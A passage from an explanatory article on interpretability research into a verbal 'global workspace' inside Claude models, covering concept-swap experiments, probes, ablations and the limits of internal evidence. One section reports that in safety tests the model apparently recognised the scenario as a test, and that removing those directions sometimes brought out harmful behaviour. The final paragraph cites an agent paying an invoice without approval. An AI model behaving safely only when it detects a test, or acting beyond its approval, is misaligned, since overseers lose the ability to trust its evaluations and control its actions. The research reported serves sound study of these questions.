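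When Claude completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appeared in this list, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, these swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

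Swapping the middle step, "spider", took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, "8", so the model seems to have used "spider" before it had computed the number. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction already contained the answer.

The model could also use the same content for different purposes. Swapping "France" for "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps gave the expected answer. Swaps of numbers failed especially often, either because Claude handles small numbers elsewhere or because the method doesn't capture them well.

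These experiments also show in a real model why a probe isn't enough. When Claude read a Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" appeared in the list whatever the task. When the researchers asked for a famous author in the passage's language, swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the list changed Claude's answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked Claude to continue the passage, it went on in Spanish despite the swap, so only naming an author depended on the word in the list.

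In a further test, the researchers built a probe for the unstated step in two-step questions. Only about 10% to 15% of the probe's variance lay in the workspace, but swapping that part changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest changed it in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers held the workspace fixed. Most of what the probe picked up therefore had little direct influence on the answer.

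Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten strongest workspace directions at each position, not counting those for words the model was about to say. Even the heaviest removal hardly changed Sonnet 4.5's results on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Someone who saw only the MMLU scores could not have told the damaged model from the intact one. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it could keep intermediate results in the text.

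The workspace extended from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network's layers. It typically had about 25 active directions at a time, which accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

In some safety tests, it also held words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the situation as a test. Removing the directions for these words sometimes brought out harmful behaviour that the model had not shown before. A good result on such a test may therefore depend on the model recognising it as a test, although removing the directions could have had other effects.

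Claude's workspace only partly resembles the brain. In the theory, separate processes compete to enter the workspace and signals circulate in loops, but Claude's workspace operates during a single pass through the layers, and the researchers did not find clearly separate processes. Their method also recognises only concepts that match a single token. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences, and Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an independent explanation that reproduces a small example on an open model, also concludes that the finding doesn't settle that question.

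According to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the company invited several experts to respond, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neural version of global workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) disclose that they discussed the report with an Anthropic researcher while Anthropic was still revising it, partly in response to their questions. They are outside experts, but their commentary is not an independent replication.

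### What internal evidence leaves open

Researchers can rarely record every part of a network, and the missing parts can matter a great deal. A study by He and colleagues examined networks of four units in which only three could be recorded. The aim was to measure integrated information, which depends on how the units influence one another. The same recordings were compatible with any value from 0 to about 0.33 bits and also with 1.13 bits, when the largest possible value was 1.21 bits. Further recording from the same three units could not narrow this down.

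In a network with two unrecorded units, the recordings depended only on the product of the two units' *fidelities*. A unit has a fidelity of 1 if it never makes an error and 0 if its output is random. Fidelities of 0.8 and 0.4 have the same product as 0.64 and 0.5, so a researcher who only records the network can't tell these pairs apart. Setting one of the unrecorded units by hand distinguishes them, because that unit's own errors no longer affect the result.

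Even complete access to a network's internals may leave several explanations of how it works. In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues examined very small networks trained on logical functions, and found that different circuits, and different algorithms, could satisfy the usual standards for explaining the same network. Denis Sutter and colleagues showed that year that, under fairly mild assumptions, researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they may use any translation, however complicated, between the network's activations and the algorithm's steps. Anderson's argument about mental images rests on the same weakness, since a sufficiently flexible translation can make one mechanism look like another. Researchers can limit this problem by restricting the translation in advance, for example to single directions in the activations, and by testing the explanation on new inputs.

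A circuit also explains less than its name may suggest. The study by He and colleagues swapped attention heads only at the last position in the text, so it found the heads that carry an answer at that point, but not all the earlier steps that produced it. The heads that complete a sentence about Mary and John may play no part in planning a trip or checking an invoice. To support a claim about reasoning in general, researchers would have to find the same mechanism in many tasks and show that disrupting it impairs performance on all of them. Gurnee and colleagues came closer by testing 14 tasks, but most of their evidence concerns short problems rather than jobs that last for hours.

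The model's internals are only part of what produces an agent's behavior. To explain why an agent paid an invoice without asking for approval, researchers would need both the model's activations and a record of what the harness put in the prompt at each step.
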